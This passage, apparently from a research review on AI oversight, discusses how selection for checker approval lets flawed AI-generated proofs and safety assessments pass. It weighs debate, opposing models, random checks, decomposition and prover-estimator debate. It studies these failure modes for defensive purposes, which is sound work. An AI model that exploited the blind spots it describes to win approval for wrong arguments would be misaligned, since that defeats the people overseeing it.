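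Commenters on the post raised two more difficulties. First, many questions have no true answers to compare people's answers with, so it is unclear how to measure ε. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could provide better answers for some questions. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, but this bases ε on what is practical rather than what is safe. Second, all the questions that bear on a claim may together make up less than ε of μ. Bob could then overrule all of them, and Alice would lose even if the claim were true.

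In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI systems that do AI safety research. They argue that even systems without hidden goals could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments. Training for human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. These errors may also be unlike human ones, so reviewers won't know to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Borderline steps lack clear criteria, and the example of the test for a rare disease shows that people systematically misjudge some steps.

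In most sciences, later results expose such errors. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible medium after experiments went against it. Bowkis and colleagues think that safety research can't rely on this, because the mistake might come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. Proofs about decades-long forecasts have a milder version of this problem. Bowkis and colleagues present no experiment, but their argument agrees with the selection arithmetic, and the RLHF study found the predicted effect on a small scale.

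### Replies and their limits

One response is to train an *opposing model* to point out the weakest step. Checkers then don't have to notice the flaw unaided, and an objection gives them a reason to look for evidence against the prover. According to Zhang and colleagues, judges in experiments have done better when two models argue for opposite answers than when they question a single model that has to defend a wrong answer half the time. But Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges using such a method did better than people who only read a leading model's preferred answer.

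Selection affects the opposing model too. If it can raise 20 objections to a sound proof, and each has an independent 5% chance of persuading the checkers, it will defeat the proof 64% of the time. Borderline steps make this easy, since there is always a true objection to calling a four-tonne van heavy. An opposing model trained on the same data as the prover may also miss the same flaws.

It is also hard to measure the quality of objections. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that a judge can correctly reject a solution for a mistaken reason, and most oversight studies record only the verdict. Their datasets therefore include expert notes on where the real error is. In three of the datasets, experts labelled each sentence, and the evaluation leaves out sentences that no majority labelled either correct or flawed. This is sensible for a benchmark, but a model's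 score then gives little information about how it handles borderline steps.

Another reply is a *rule that doubtful steps fail*. This makes bad proofs pass less often, but to keep the chance that at least one of 20 bad proofs passes at 5%, checkers could accept a bad proof only about once in 390 tries. The rule also does nothing about steps that mislead everybody, because nobody doubts those.

Zhang and colleagues observe that, in general, each extra check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a conference schedule breaks one of its ten requirements, and the organiser checks requirements at random. She needs 29 checks to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. If she wrongly finds a fault in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 29 only 75% of the time. If she wrongly finds one in 5% of checks, it passes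 only 23% of the time.

Choosing requirements at random has a great advantage here, because the prover can't know which one she will check. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit whatever the prover does, provided there are bounds on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. For a schedule, counting the requirements gives the first bound, but there is no such count for steps in ordinary language. Selecting for steps that get accepted also undermines the bound on the person's mistakes.

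Checkers can also *demand finer steps*. This helps when the finer version replaces a judgment with something they can look up, such as the weight limit in the closure order. Kirchner and colleagues' result with GPT-4 is another reason to check small pieces. But splitting a weak step may make it look stronger even when the prover is honest, and a prover trained for acceptance will tend to split steps wherever that has worked before. Each request also gives the prover another attempt, so checkers should count it as one. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions will still need judgment and that experts will disagree about them. They think decomposition is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and say how often this holds is an open question.

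The last reply is to change what counts as a good argument. In the *prover–estimator debate* of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one model, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, assigns each part a probability of being true. The conclusion must be *stable*, meaning that small changes in those probabilities don't change it much. In their example, a prover that has to show that a piece of code works must supply enough tests that the code is still likely to be correct even if the estimator is unsure about each individual test.

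Two invented arguments show the difference. One is a chain of ten steps, all of which must hold, and the other consists of three independent arguments, any one of which is enough:

| | Estimate for each part | Conclusion | Conclusion if each estimate is 0.03 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of ten steps | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Three independent arguments | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Stability weakens premise 1 of the selection argument, because slightly generous verdicts on many borderline steps no longer add up to an accepted proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always win if it finds just one stable breakdown into solvable parts. They also prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computation as its opponent. The method rejects unstable arguments.

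Honest provers are at a disadvantage when their only argument is a long chain. Entailment trees are usually chains of this kind because every step has to hold, so a tree with several borderline steps would fail even if its conclusion were true. The prover would have to remove the borderline steps or find another argument for the same conclusion.

Stability also protects only against small errors. Readers who conclude that Ana has the disease make a large error, since she is almost certainly well. Separate arguments can also share a flaw. If the three arguments in the table all depend on one assumption that has a 0.80 chance of being true, and are otherwise certain, the conclusion has a 0.80 chance of being true, not 0.99. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that all appear to show that a system is safe and all rest on the same theory of how such systems behave. They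 say that existing oversight methods, including debate, don't yet deal satisfactorily with this kind of correlated evidence.
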